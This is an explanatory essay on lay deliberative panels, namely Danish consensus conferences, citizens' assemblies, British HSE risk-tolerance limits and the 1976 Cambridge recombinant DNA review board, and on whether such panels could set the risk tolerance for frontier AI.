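# Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies on technology, and whether they could set the risk tolerance for frontier AI

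## What lay panels are and what setting a risk tolerance means

A lay panel is a group of people without special training in a subject who hear evidence on it, question experts and reach a joint recommendation. Public authorities have convened lay panels on genetically modified food, climate policy, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Authorities could go further and ask a panel to set the risk tolerance for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The panel would then decide how much danger from those models is worth accepting for their benefits.

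Most of the recent panels are mini-publics, whose members are chosen by a lottery that organisers usually balance so that the group resembles the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the members as giving their views on a policy question on behalf of everyone else, after a long period of learning and discussion. Selection by lottery, or sortition, goes back to ancient Athens and has become more common again since the 2010s. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, charts 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, based on a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

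### The main formats

The consensus conference is a Danish format, dating from 1987, in which about 15 volunteers question experts in public and write an agreed report. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 OECD report, describes the usual procedure. The panel spends a preparatory weekend studying the subject and drawing up its questions. On the first day of the conference, scientists, practitioners and policy makers present their positions and the panel questions them. The members then deliberate and write their report, marking the points on which they all agree. On the last day they present it to the experts and to politicians, with the press and the public in the room.

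A citizens' jury is a mini-public, usually of 12 to 50 people, that hears witnesses on a narrow question over a few days. Ned Crosby devised it in the United States in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. His Jefferson Center used 12 to 24 jurors, who usually sat for three to six days in a row. Organisers in Canada and Australia later enlarged the format to around 36 to 45 people and spread the meetings over several weekends, because they thought people needed more time to learn.

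Citizens' assemblies are larger, typically 40 to 150 people, and last much longer. Members first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the decision, and they can often ask for more speakers. They also consider other citizens' views, through hearings or written submissions. Trained facilitators then lead them through the options, and the members vote. A recommendation usually passes by majority, and a minority report often records the dissent.

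The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, questions experts, discusses the issue in moderated groups and then answers a questionnaire again. The organisers publish how opinion changed. The deliberative poll is a borderline case of a lay panel because the participants don't produce a joint text.

The sizes and durations below are averages from the OECD's data.

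| Format | Average size | Selection | Average duration | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | Volunteers; random selection in the cases the OECD counted | 4 days over 2 weeks | Agreed report |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | Two-stage lottery, or a balanced sample from a polling firm | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | Two-stage lottery, or a balanced sample from a polling firm | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually by majority vote |
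| Deliberative poll | 226 | Random sample, often through a polling firm | 1.6 consecutive days | Survey results before and after |

The figures for assemblies come from only six cases, which had between 36 and 161 members. The OECD counted only processes that a public authority had commissioned, that selected members at random, and that met face to face for at least one full day. Its data therefore leave out most deliberative polls, which were academic experiments, and any panel that a company commissioned for itself.

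A panel's name does not reliably indicate its format. British authorities ran many citizens' juries in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and these earned a poor reputation for their design and impact. Česnulaitytė thinks this is a likely reason British organisers later called similar panels citizens' assemblies. The OECD classified five self-described assemblies, three in the United Kingdom and two in Canada, as juries.

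A panel's size and the form of its result both affect how it would handle a question about acceptable risk. In a simple random draw of 16 people, a view held by one person in ten would be missing about 19% of the time; in a draw of 90, this would almost never happen. If a panel must reach consensus, a single member can block a figure, which may push the panel towards wording vague enough for everyone to accept. A vote can produce a definite limit even if a minority objects. A deliberative poll would produce a range of preferred limits, and somebody else would still have to choose one.

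### How a two-stage lottery works

Open calls for participants tend to attract people who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note in another chapter of the OECD report. In 59% of the cases they studied, organisers used a two-stage lottery instead.

The convenor, the body that calls the panel and receives its recommendations, begins by inviting randomly selected people or households. A process in a small community usually starts with at least 2,000 invitations, and a national one may need around 30,000. The letter explains the subject, the dates and members' duties. People who reply that they are willing to take part form the pool.

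Organisers then draw the panel at random from this pool, subject to quotas, which as standard cover age, gender, place of residence and some marker of income or education. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) defines a quota as a lower and an upper limit on the number of panel members from a given group. The final panel has to satisfy all the limits, and computer scientists have written algorithms that make the random selection as fair as possible within them.

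Another 22% of the OECD cases used only one stage, in which a polling firm typically recruited a balanced sample directly. The Irish citizens' assemblies worked this way.

The weak point of the two-stage method is that people decide for themselves, between the two draws, whether to volunteer. Suppose a ministry invites 20,000 people to join a panel of 100, and 1,000 (5%) volunteer. Of the people invited, 30% have a degree, but graduates make up 60% of the volunteers. A purely random draw from the volunteers would give a panel with about 60 graduates. A quota on education would reduce that to 30.

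Now suppose that 40% of the people invited, or 8,000, distrust the ministry, and that only 160 of them volunteer. They make up 16% of the pool. No quota covers distrust, so if it is equally common among the graduates and non-graduates in the pool, the panel will match the census on education but contain only about 16 distrustful members. A panel that represented the population on trust as well would contain 40.

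A higher response rate limits how underrepresented distrustful people can be in the pool. If 16,000 of the 20,000 had accepted, 4,000 would have stayed away. Even if all of those had been distrustful, the other 4,000 distrustful people would have joined the pool and made up a quarter of it. At a response rate of 5%, the pool could in principle contain no distrustful people.

One remedy is to add a quota for attitudes. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK in 2020 asked potential members how concerned they were about climate change and used the answers to balance the panel, whereas the French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019–2020 used only demographic quotas. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for both choices. Demographic traits may correlate only weakly with opinions, so a panel can match the census and still lack a range of views. But a convenor that adjusts the mix of opinions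 may appear to be arranging the outcome, and nobody has settled whether rival views should have equal seats or seats in proportion to their support. An attitude quota also works only for attitudes the organisers thought to ask about.

People also leave after the draw. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education. Organisers keep alternates for this reason. Payment may help with recruitment. Members received a fee or at least some of their costs in 57% of the cases for which the OECD had data, but the OECD did not have response rates for different social groups, so it could not test the effect of payment.

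Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė concede that random selection is statistically imperfect but judge that it gives a more mixed group than any other way of recruiting, including an open call. Even so, we can be confident that a panel resembles the public only in the traits the organisers balanced it on, and attitudes to risk are not among the standard ones.

### What a risk tolerance is

A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker will accept for a given benefit. The benefit is part of the definition because people may accept a danger they would otherwise refuse in return for a reliable electricity supply.

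British regulators have put figures on tolerable risk since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. There HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means taking it more or less as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible.

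HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry and divided risks into three regions. The figures are an individual's annual chance of dying from the hazard.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
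| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

A risk tolerance, as defined above, corresponds to the line between the unacceptable and the tolerable region. An operator in the tolerable region must still keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

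HSE chose these figures by comparing them with risks that people already ran. An annual risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group of British workers, such as mining faceworkers, ordinarily accepted. HSE set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, which happened to equal the average annual chance of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change their ordinary behaviour. These comparisons show which risks a society lives with but not whether people have agreed to them, and HSE had to use judgement to turn the comparisons into limits.

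HSE also described the limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and acknowledged that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explained that whether a risk was unacceptable often depended more on public concern about the hazard than on the risk to any one individual. This concern tends to be strong when an accident could kill many people at once, or when the hazard endangers children or other vulnerable groups.

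HSE therefore proposed a separate criterion for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this criterion on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE had studied the risk they posed to nearby residents, Parliament discussed the reports, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion might not hold for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI models differ even more from a chemical works, so a limit for them would need a fresh judgement.

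### How likely, how much, and who decides

The HSE limits involve three easily confused questions: how likely a harm is, how much likelihood is acceptable, and who may decide.

Estimating the likelihood is mainly technical work, although HSE accepted that the assumptions behind an estimate can involve value judgements. For a nuclear plant, engineers trace the sequences of faults that could end in a release of radioactivity and calculate the chance of each sequence, allowing for human error. In 1992 HSE estimated the chance of a large release from a modern plant at significantly less than 1 in 100,000 per year, and stressed that all such figures were broad estimates.

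An estimate of this kind doesn't determine how much risk people should tolerate. Michael Barnes, who conducted the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the risk of death for any member of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as its ceiling for large industrial plants in general and adopted Barnes's stricter figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. The limits differed because of judgments about which plants a limit should cover and how much it was reasonable to demand of them, not because of how often reactors fail.

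HSE wrote in 1992 that whether a risk is tolerable is a judgement "not [...] for experts alone" but for the people who have to bear the risk, and that it was for Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the dangers. HSE nevertheless drafted the limits. The public could comment on the 1988 text, and the Hinkley Point inquiry examined it.

HSE expected society to settle such matters through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes, and did not mention panels chosen by lottery. A convenor that wanted a lay panel to set the risk tolerance for frontier AI would first have to define the panel's mandate, meaning what the convenor commits to do with the recommendations. An advisory mandate would let the panel propose a limit but leave the choice to an existing authority, whereas a binding mandate would let a few dozen people decide how much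 risk everyone else has to accept.

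## The Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, organised more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and its closure in 2011–2012. The panels could only advise. In *Consensus Conferences*, Hamlett lists 15 other countries, including the United States, where organisers have tried the format, and judges that none adopted it as thoroughly as Denmark.

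### From medical panels to lay panels

The consensus conference began as a way for specialists to assess medical treatments. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) dates the American original to 1977. A subcommittee of the Danish Medical Research Council borrowed the format from the US National Institutes of Health and, with the Danish Hospital Institute, ran six conferences between 1983 and early 1989, on subjects from tooth decay to dementia.

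Jorgensen explains how these medical conferences worked in *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*. A planning committee wrote the main questions and chose the experts and a separate panel to question them. On the first day, the experts presented about 15 papers to an audience of around 150, mostly medical professionals. The panel met in private that evening to prepare its questions, put them to the experts the next morning, and spent the afternoon, evening and night writing a statement. On the third morning, it presented the statement to the experts, who could correct only factual mistakes.

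The questioning panel at the Danish medical conferences already included journalists, politicians and patient representatives as well as doctors and academics, and it could disagree with the experts. At the first conference, in November 1983, the panel found no evidence that general mammography screening was effective and declined to recommend it, although the experts present took the opposite view. Denmark still had no general screening when Jorgensen wrote, whereas Sweden had introduced it. Jorgensen thought the conferences had some influence on health planning but acknowledged that nobody had evaluated the programme.

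Organisers in other fields then filled the questioning panel with citizens selected to represent the population. These citizens knew less about the subject than a doctor or health journalist would, so they first attended two weekend seminars. The Board of Technology also let the panel write the questions, which the planning committee had done in the medical version. The night of drafting and the rule on factual corrections stayed the same. Hendriks writes that the change was meant to show policymakers how a new technology would fit into society and to start an informed public debate.

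### The Board's duties

The Danish parliament set up the first Board in 1986 as a temporary body and replaced it with an independent public institution under Act No. 375 of 14 June 1995. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists the Board's original functions. The Board had to spread knowledge about technology and its effects on people, society and the environment, and support parliament's work with assessments and ideas for political action. Parliament also expected it to build on action research, social science in which researchers work with the people they study. None of these functions obliged parliament to debate a panel's report.

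Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation, describes the Board as it was in 2001. The research minister appointed the chair and three of the ten other governors directly, and chose the rest from nominees of industry, trade unions, employers, local authorities, adult educators and the research councils. The state paid the Board about 13 million kroner a year (then $1.7 million), with a third each going to administration, technology assessment and public education. The Board depended on this money, though the government did not direct its work.

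### How a conference worked

Every year the Board asked members of parliament, organisations, companies and citizens to suggest topics. The governors picked about 20 from well over 100 suggestions. Staff then checked what others were already doing on each topic and whether the Board's methods would help, and wrote a two-page report on each. The governors chose six or seven projects from these, normally including only one or two consensus conferences. Topics had to involve technology and were usually controversial.

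Sources differ on parliament's role in initiating conferences. Hamlett writes that members could request one several months before they had to deal with an issue. According to Participedia's account, which draws on an interview with one of the Board's project managers, parliament did not usually initiate projects. Hendriks reports that members or committees directly instigated some conferences, so such requests probably happened but were uncommon.

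*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) explains that the Board formed a planning committee of six to eight professionals from different disciplines for each conference. A science journalist often wrote an introduction to the subject, which the committee had to approve before the panel received it. The committee also drew up a list of possible experts.

The Board recruited 14 to 16 citizens and took their social background into account. It tried to screen out "hidden experts", applicants with specialist knowledge of the topic. Because people had to apply or accept an invitation, these panels had the same self-selection problem as the two-stage lottery.

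The panel met for two preparatory weekends. On the first, members got to know each other, read the background material and raised their concerns about the technology. On the second, they turned those concerns into questions and chose experts from a list suggested by the committee. Because the panel wrote the questions, it was difficult for the convenor to keep an awkward subject off the agenda. The panel had less control over who answered, since it could choose only from the committee's list.

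The public part lasted four days. For the first two, the experts answered the panel's questions in front of an audience, often of 50 to 100 people. A chairperson or facilitator kept the experts to the questions. Between sessions the panel withdrew to clear up misunderstandings and prepare further questions. The members then wrote their report with a facilitator's help, often working into the early hours. According to *The Danish consensus conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, members were supposed to agree by reaching a shared understanding through discussion, rather than by majority vote or bargaining.

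The experts could then correct only technical errors, as at the medical conferences. Hendriks notes that at some conferences they had a right of reply, after which the panel could revise its report. The panel presented the final report at a press conference, and the Board sent it to parliament and interested organisations. For some topics, the Board then paid for local debates and educational material.

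The rule on corrections depends on someone being able to tell a factual error from a judgement. This is easy when a panel misquotes a failure rate, but harder when it writes that scientists don't understand a risk well enough for it to be permitted, because an expert could present disagreement with that judgement as a factual correction.

### The 1987 conference on gene technology

The Board's first consensus conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. The lay panel may have changed national policy, but the timing is weak evidence for this because Danish politicians were already cautious.

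In 1986, the year before the panel met, parliament passed a law against releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that other countries had only advisory rules on genetic engineering research. The environment minister could approve a release "in special cases". Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, calls the law a virtual ban and attributes it to a heated public debate in the mid-1980s. Parliament also funded a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990, because legislation alone could not create trust.

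The 1986 law dealt with releasing organisms and left open whether the state should fund research on animals, so the panel may have affected that decision. Showing this would require evidence that parliament would otherwise have approved the money, such as members who changed their position after reading the report. The public debate that produced the 1986 law could equally have shaped both the panel's views and parliament's vote. The conference seems most likely to have given a cautious parliament one more reason for a decision it was already inclined to take. Denmark relaxed the ban in 1991, which Toft attributes to a European directive.

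Other conferences preceded decisions too. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against irradiating food other than dry spices. Another panel said employers should never require blood tests from job applicants. Parliament banned the practice in 1992, and Participedia attributes the ban partly to the conference. This claim is more specific than the one about 1987, because the panel's demand and the ban concerned the same practice, but Participedia's account is based largely on the Board's own information.

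Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, were more sceptical of the Danish record. They found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy, though they accepted that the Board may have had wider influence through its other activities.

### Infertility, gene therapy and modified food

The 1993 conference on infertility met at the Danish parliament from 29 October to 1 November, with 13 panel members. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Infertility* (2020) records that it had an impact, but lists only changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. The Board's two main tasks were to inform the public and to inform parliament, so such changes would count as success on the first. Meeting in parliament made it easy for politicians to attend but did not commit them to anything.

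In September 1995 an 11-member panel met for four days in a Copenhagen theatre to consider gene therapy, which treats disease by transferring genetic material into a patient's cells. Human tests had begun in 1990, and researchers expected to carry out more than 100 in 1995. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), the organisers wanted to clarify whether the methods were free of risk, whether future generations could inherit the changes, what treatment would cost, and how it might alter people's view of themselves and of disease. The panel also had to consider whether Denmark should allow the treatment.

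This is close to a decision about risk tolerance, but the panel had to rely on what experts told it. For instance, the experts said that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish patenting practice. Few lay people could have checked this in four days without another expert present who knew patent law and was willing to disagree.

A panel of 14 considered genetically modified food in March 1999. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) summarises its conclusions. The members saw few or no direct advantages in the products at the time but thought some might emerge later. They rejected a complete ban and asked for very strict regulation, with thorough risk evaluation before any test or production. They also wanted rules to prevent monopolies, access to the modified plants for developing countries, and more public research so that regulators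 would be as competent as the manufacturers.

These recommendations set conditions for approval but do not specify how much risk a regulator should accept once a company has met those conditions. The panel also treated the distribution of power and benefits as part of the problem, so a regulator that asked it only for an acceptable level of risk would have missed much of what concerned its members. Participedia has no information on whether any of the recommendations became policy.

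### What members of parliament thought

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) studied the conferences' influence on parliament and public debate. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative opinion poll on how many people knew of the conferences. He concluded that public participation could help elected institutions assess technology but should not replace their own assessment. He also thought it more likely to be effective where it was connected to a strong and articulate civil society.

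Participedia quotes a recent European study of the conferences' influence on parliament, which it does not name but whose description fits Joss's survey. The study found that 75% of members of parliament knew of the conferences, and about half of those (about 37% of all members) had attended one. Only 13% of the members who knew of them (about 10% of all members) felt that they sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives such as laws and guidelines.

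The attendance figure is high for an event that politicians were free to ignore. The influence figure is very low, especially since a single parliamentary discussion would have been enough for a yes answer. Both figures need some caution. If they come from a postal survey, they describe only the members who replied, and those who had attended a conference may have been more likely to reply. Members may also have picked up a panel's ideas from newspapers without knowing their source.

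The Board's staff had a more favourable impression. Hamlett reports that they pointed to how often rival groups cited the conference reports in parliamentary debates. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, whom Horst and Irwin quote, went further in 2007 and claimed that the findings routinely entered parliamentary discussion. The survey gives little support to his claim. A citation in a debate also does not prove influence, because a politician can quote a panel to support a position he or she already held.

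Timing explains part of the weak uptake. According to Participedia, the Board's reports sometimes arrived years before parliament took up an issue and sometimes a few months after it had decided. A committee that had requested a report would have been waiting for it, but the governors chose most topics themselves. By contrast, Jorgensen mentions that the prime minister asked for a consensus conference on water pollution, and its results immediately affected parliament's decision. This is consistent with the idea that uptake depends heavily on whether a decision-maker wanted the advice, though one case can't establish it.

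### How a panel questioned its experts in 2003

Blok's study covers one conference in detail. In May 2003 a panel examined environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental damage so that governments can compare it with the cost of prevention. The subject was politically sensitive. The right-of-centre government elected in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and created an institute for environmental assessment under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician well known for criticising environmentalists. Opponents suspected the institute existed to justify spending cuts.

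The panel heard 19 experts: nine economists, seven of whom specialised in the environment, four natural scientists, three political scientists, and three others who covered ethics, sociology and nature conservation. Blok noticed that none of them was a self-declared ecological economist, although Denmark had several. Ecological economists often criticise the mainstream approach, so they could have challenged the environmental economists from inside the profession.

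Two features of the set-up limited the discussion. The Board wanted to avoid a quarrel for or against environmental economics, so in its introductory material it assumed that the method would become more influential and asked about its strengths and weaknesses. The panel could still have rejected the method, but that would have looked unrealistic. The panel also separated its questions about ethics and culture from those about science. The economists mostly answered the technical questions, and other experts dealt with ethics and politics. This kept the experts within their fields, but it also implied that the economics itself contained no value judgements.

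Two speakers did not fit this division. A natural scientist argued that economists defined uncertainty too narrowly, leaving out dangers that nobody had yet thought of. An environmental sociologist with experience in the economists' survey methods proposed a discount rate of zero.

A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. Suppose pollution will cause damage worth 1 million kroner in 50 years. At a rate of 3% the damage counts as about 228,000 kroner today, at 6% as about 54,000, and at zero as the full million. The choice of rate can decide whether prevention appears worthwhile. The sociologist's proposal led the economists to argue about the right rate in front of the panel, which could see how far they disagreed. The economists treated the rate as a scientific matter, but the panel worried that somebody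 could manipulate it.

The panel concluded that environmental economics could be a useful practical tool if analysts stated their uncertainties publicly, worked with other disciplines and left ethical decisions to politicians. The members summed up their view as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". Their points about ethics and about treating people as consumers rather than citizens repeated the sociologist's presentation almost word for word.

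Blok thinks the economists did badly because they failed to reflect on their own values. The project coordinator told him that panel members had lost some respect for the economists because these experts were unable to listen. Some of the economists complained afterwards that it was the citizens who would not listen. The sociologist may also simply have been a better speaker, and Blok says she made the best use of the event's dramatic side. He had no access to the panel's private discussions and had to infer from the final text whom the members had believed, so he can't tell whether her argument or her delivery persuaded them. Either way, one well-chosen witness had a large effect on the report, which gives whoever compiles the list of experts considerable power.

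The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's statement. Blok suggests this was because the government was already committed to environmental economics. The coordinator called the lack of interest disappointing and untypical.

### Consensus as a political ideal

Horst and Irwin ask why people expected the panels to agree. They call the active process of seeking and expecting agreement across society "consensusing", and they argue that in Denmark this expectation grew out of a particular political history.

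They trace it to N.F.S. Grundtvig (1783–1872), a priest, poet and politician, although they treat him as shorthand for many influences, not as the sole cause. Grundtvig wanted ordinary Danes to become a people through education and dialogue, so he promoted "folk high schools". He thought that farmers understood practical life better than university scholars did. His ideal was a *folkelig* society, a word that combines "popular", "national" and "unassuming". From the late 1960s, left-wing critics of science drew on this tradition. They argued that experts were biased by their specialism and that only a lay person could judge a technology from the standpoint of society as a whole. If that is right, a lay panel's agreement expresses the common good, and a panel that hasn't reached agreement hasn't finished its work.

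Horst and Irwin conclude that the conferences mattered more as a performance of this national ideal than as a source of policy advice. This would help explain why Denmark kept a format with so little visible effect on legislation. The claim is difficult to test, however, and does not help a decision-maker choose a policy. It is more useful as a warning about copying the format. Danish panel members could draw on a shared language and national identity, but a panel from a more divided country, or from several countries, might have to create a sense of common purpose from nothing.

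Critics have also objected to consensus as a goal. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks conflict is an unavoidable part of democracy and that talk of consensus hides it. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who study science and society, asked in 2007 why agreement should be better input for policy than a clear account of where people disagree. Blok similarly suggests that the conferences were most valuable for exposing disagreement among experts, and that consensus may be too ambitious in the most intractable controversies.

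Horst and Irwin point out that people might reach consensus on modified food if they all agreed that the problem was to establish an acceptable level of risk, and also agreed on the methods and the possible solutions. In practice they often disagree about what the problem is. A panel told to set a risk tolerance starts from the convenor's definition of the problem. Members who think the real issue is who profits from a technology, or whether anyone needs it, may sign an agreed figure that does not reflect their main concern.

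Seeking agreement still has advantages. A panel that must agree has to answer the minority's objections or change its text, whereas a majority vote would let it ignore them. A unanimous report also makes it harder for politicians to pick the faction they prefer. Klüver, who later directed the Board's successor, stresses this political value in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998). In 1992 a lay panel on the genetic modification and use of animals issued a unanimous statement, and Klüver argued that such panels have a "large political credibility" that no single academic could obtain.

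Unanimity can also be evidence of support among the wider public, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if the members judged independently, because they write the text together, late at night, with instructions to agree. Suppose 80% of the population would support a recommendation after hearing the same evidence. If 15 randomly chosen people judged it independently, they would all support it only about 3.5% of the time. With 90% support, the chance would be about 21%. Unanimity among people judging independently would therefore suggest that public support was very high. Private votes before the drafting began would show how much of the members' agreement existed beforehand.

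Consensus does not guarantee that politicians will act on it, either. The Danish Council of Ethics, an expert committee founded in 1987 to advise on new health technologies, was supposed to reach consensus but often recorded disagreement. Horst and Irwin report that even when its members agreed, politicians usually disregarded their recommendations.

### Abolition and the successor foundation

The government nearly abolished the Board in 2002. In his New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he said threatened free public debate, and his government published a list of expert committees to close. The list originally included the Board, even though it saw itself as defending ordinary citizens against experts. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote, its most recent consensus conference had been in 2005, as part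 of a larger European project with outside funding, and it had no plans for another.

The government dissolved the Board in 2011, according to Participedia's entry on the modified food conference. EPTA says a new body, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, replaced it on 20 June 2012. Both dates could be right if the government made the decision in 2011 and the Board closed the following summer. EPTA links the change to a division between left and right in Danish politics that had deepened over the previous ten years. Parties talked to each other less and had less use for independent assessments, and parliament's requests for hearings had fallen sharply over the previous five years.

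The Foundation is a private non-profit organisation that has to earn its income from projects. In 2012 it expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million). The Board's outside funding had come mainly from local and regional authorities, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and the Foundation hoped to add charities and groups of other funders. It planned rules to keep projects independent of the clients who paid for them. Its formal link with parliament was still under discussion in March 2013, when it expected a parliamentary committee to name two members of its board of representatives.

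The Foundation still uses consensus conferences, but it also works on subjects less centred on technology and for decision-makers other than the Danish parliament. It has worked with partners to run World Wide Views, a series of consultations in which citizens at many sites around the world discuss the same topic, such as global warming or biodiversity. The Foundation, which still calls itself the Danish Board of Technology, gives genetic engineering, social media and surveillance on its website as examples of technologies with both good and bad consequences.

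## Two lay boards attached to public authorities: Cambridge and NICE

The Danish panels mostly reported to politicians who had not asked for their advice. Two other lay panels each advised a public authority that had decisions to make. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board of residents to judge whether a new kind of genetic research was safe enough to go ahead. From 2002 a Citizens Council advised the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on the values behind its decisions. NICE recommends treatments for funding by the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

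### The dispute over recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s some of them began to worry about the risks. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Guideline Dilemma* (1978), they petitioned the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American research, to write guidelines. The NIH assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most. Time's *Doomsday* describes P3 laboratories as having air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air.

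Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for $600,000. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, accused its scientists of arrogance and indifference towards the city. His scientific allies included the Harvard biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard.

The city council held its first public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that high school students opened the evening by singing "This Land is Your Land". Professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then testified. After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by three months.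 *Time* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to the pause at the council's request, so the moratorium seems to have depended on their cooperation.

At the same meeting, the council voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### Who sat on the Cambridge board

The council let the city manager, James L. Sullivan, choose the members. In the letter announcing the board on 6 August, Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976).

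Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted a committee of biologists and geneticists because the subject was complex. Sullivan replied that the issue had come before the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He also mentioned the problems that could follow if scientists controlled experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore contacted residents "from different walks of life" and asked them to serve.

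The chair was Francis Comunale, the city's commissioner of health and hospitals, and the vice-chair was Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. The other members included:

- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a former city councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee
- the secretary to a hospital's board of directors
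- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee

Several members of the Cambridge board had worked in health care or local politics, so the board was not a cross-section of the city. These members could probably follow evidence about infection, or press a reluctant witness, better than most residents. The board is therefore only limited evidence of how well 15 or 100 people drawn at random would handle a similar dispute.

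### How the board worked

The board had to consider whether P3 research in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". Sullivan asked it to review the NIH guidelines, the proposed containment methods, the procedures for accidents such as fires, and the ways of checking that laboratories followed the rules. Containment could be physical, such as an air lock, or biological, which means using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

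The members could do some investigating themselves. They could ask for laboratory designs and reports from the universities' biohazard committees, seek advice from officials, and take questions from residents. They could also hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval. By contrast, the Danish panels could choose experts only from a list that somebody else had drawn up.

Sullivan gave the members the NIH guidelines and much material from both sides. The board then held "lengthy hearings", according to *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (1990). Eminent scientists had already attacked each other's views at City Hall, so nobody could easily have presented the research to the board as settled.

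Scientists on both sides approved of the result. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes Wald, a critic of the research, as saying the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and disagreed with Wald about the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is more telling because the board had just recommended letting the research proceed. It is good evidence that the board gave the critics a fair hearing, but not that it estimated the danger correctly.

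### From recommendation to law

The board concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or benefits of the experiments, according to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *One city's concern*. It still recommended allowing P3 research that met the NIH guidelines and some additional local conditions.

This was a decision about risk tolerance, though the board did not express it as a number. An annual limit like those HSE later published would have been of little use, because nobody could have calculated whether a laboratory met it. The board instead specified the precautions that would make an unknown risk tolerable. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has trained its staff or installed an air lock, but a laboratory that complies fully can still be dangerous if the people who wrote the rules overlooked something.

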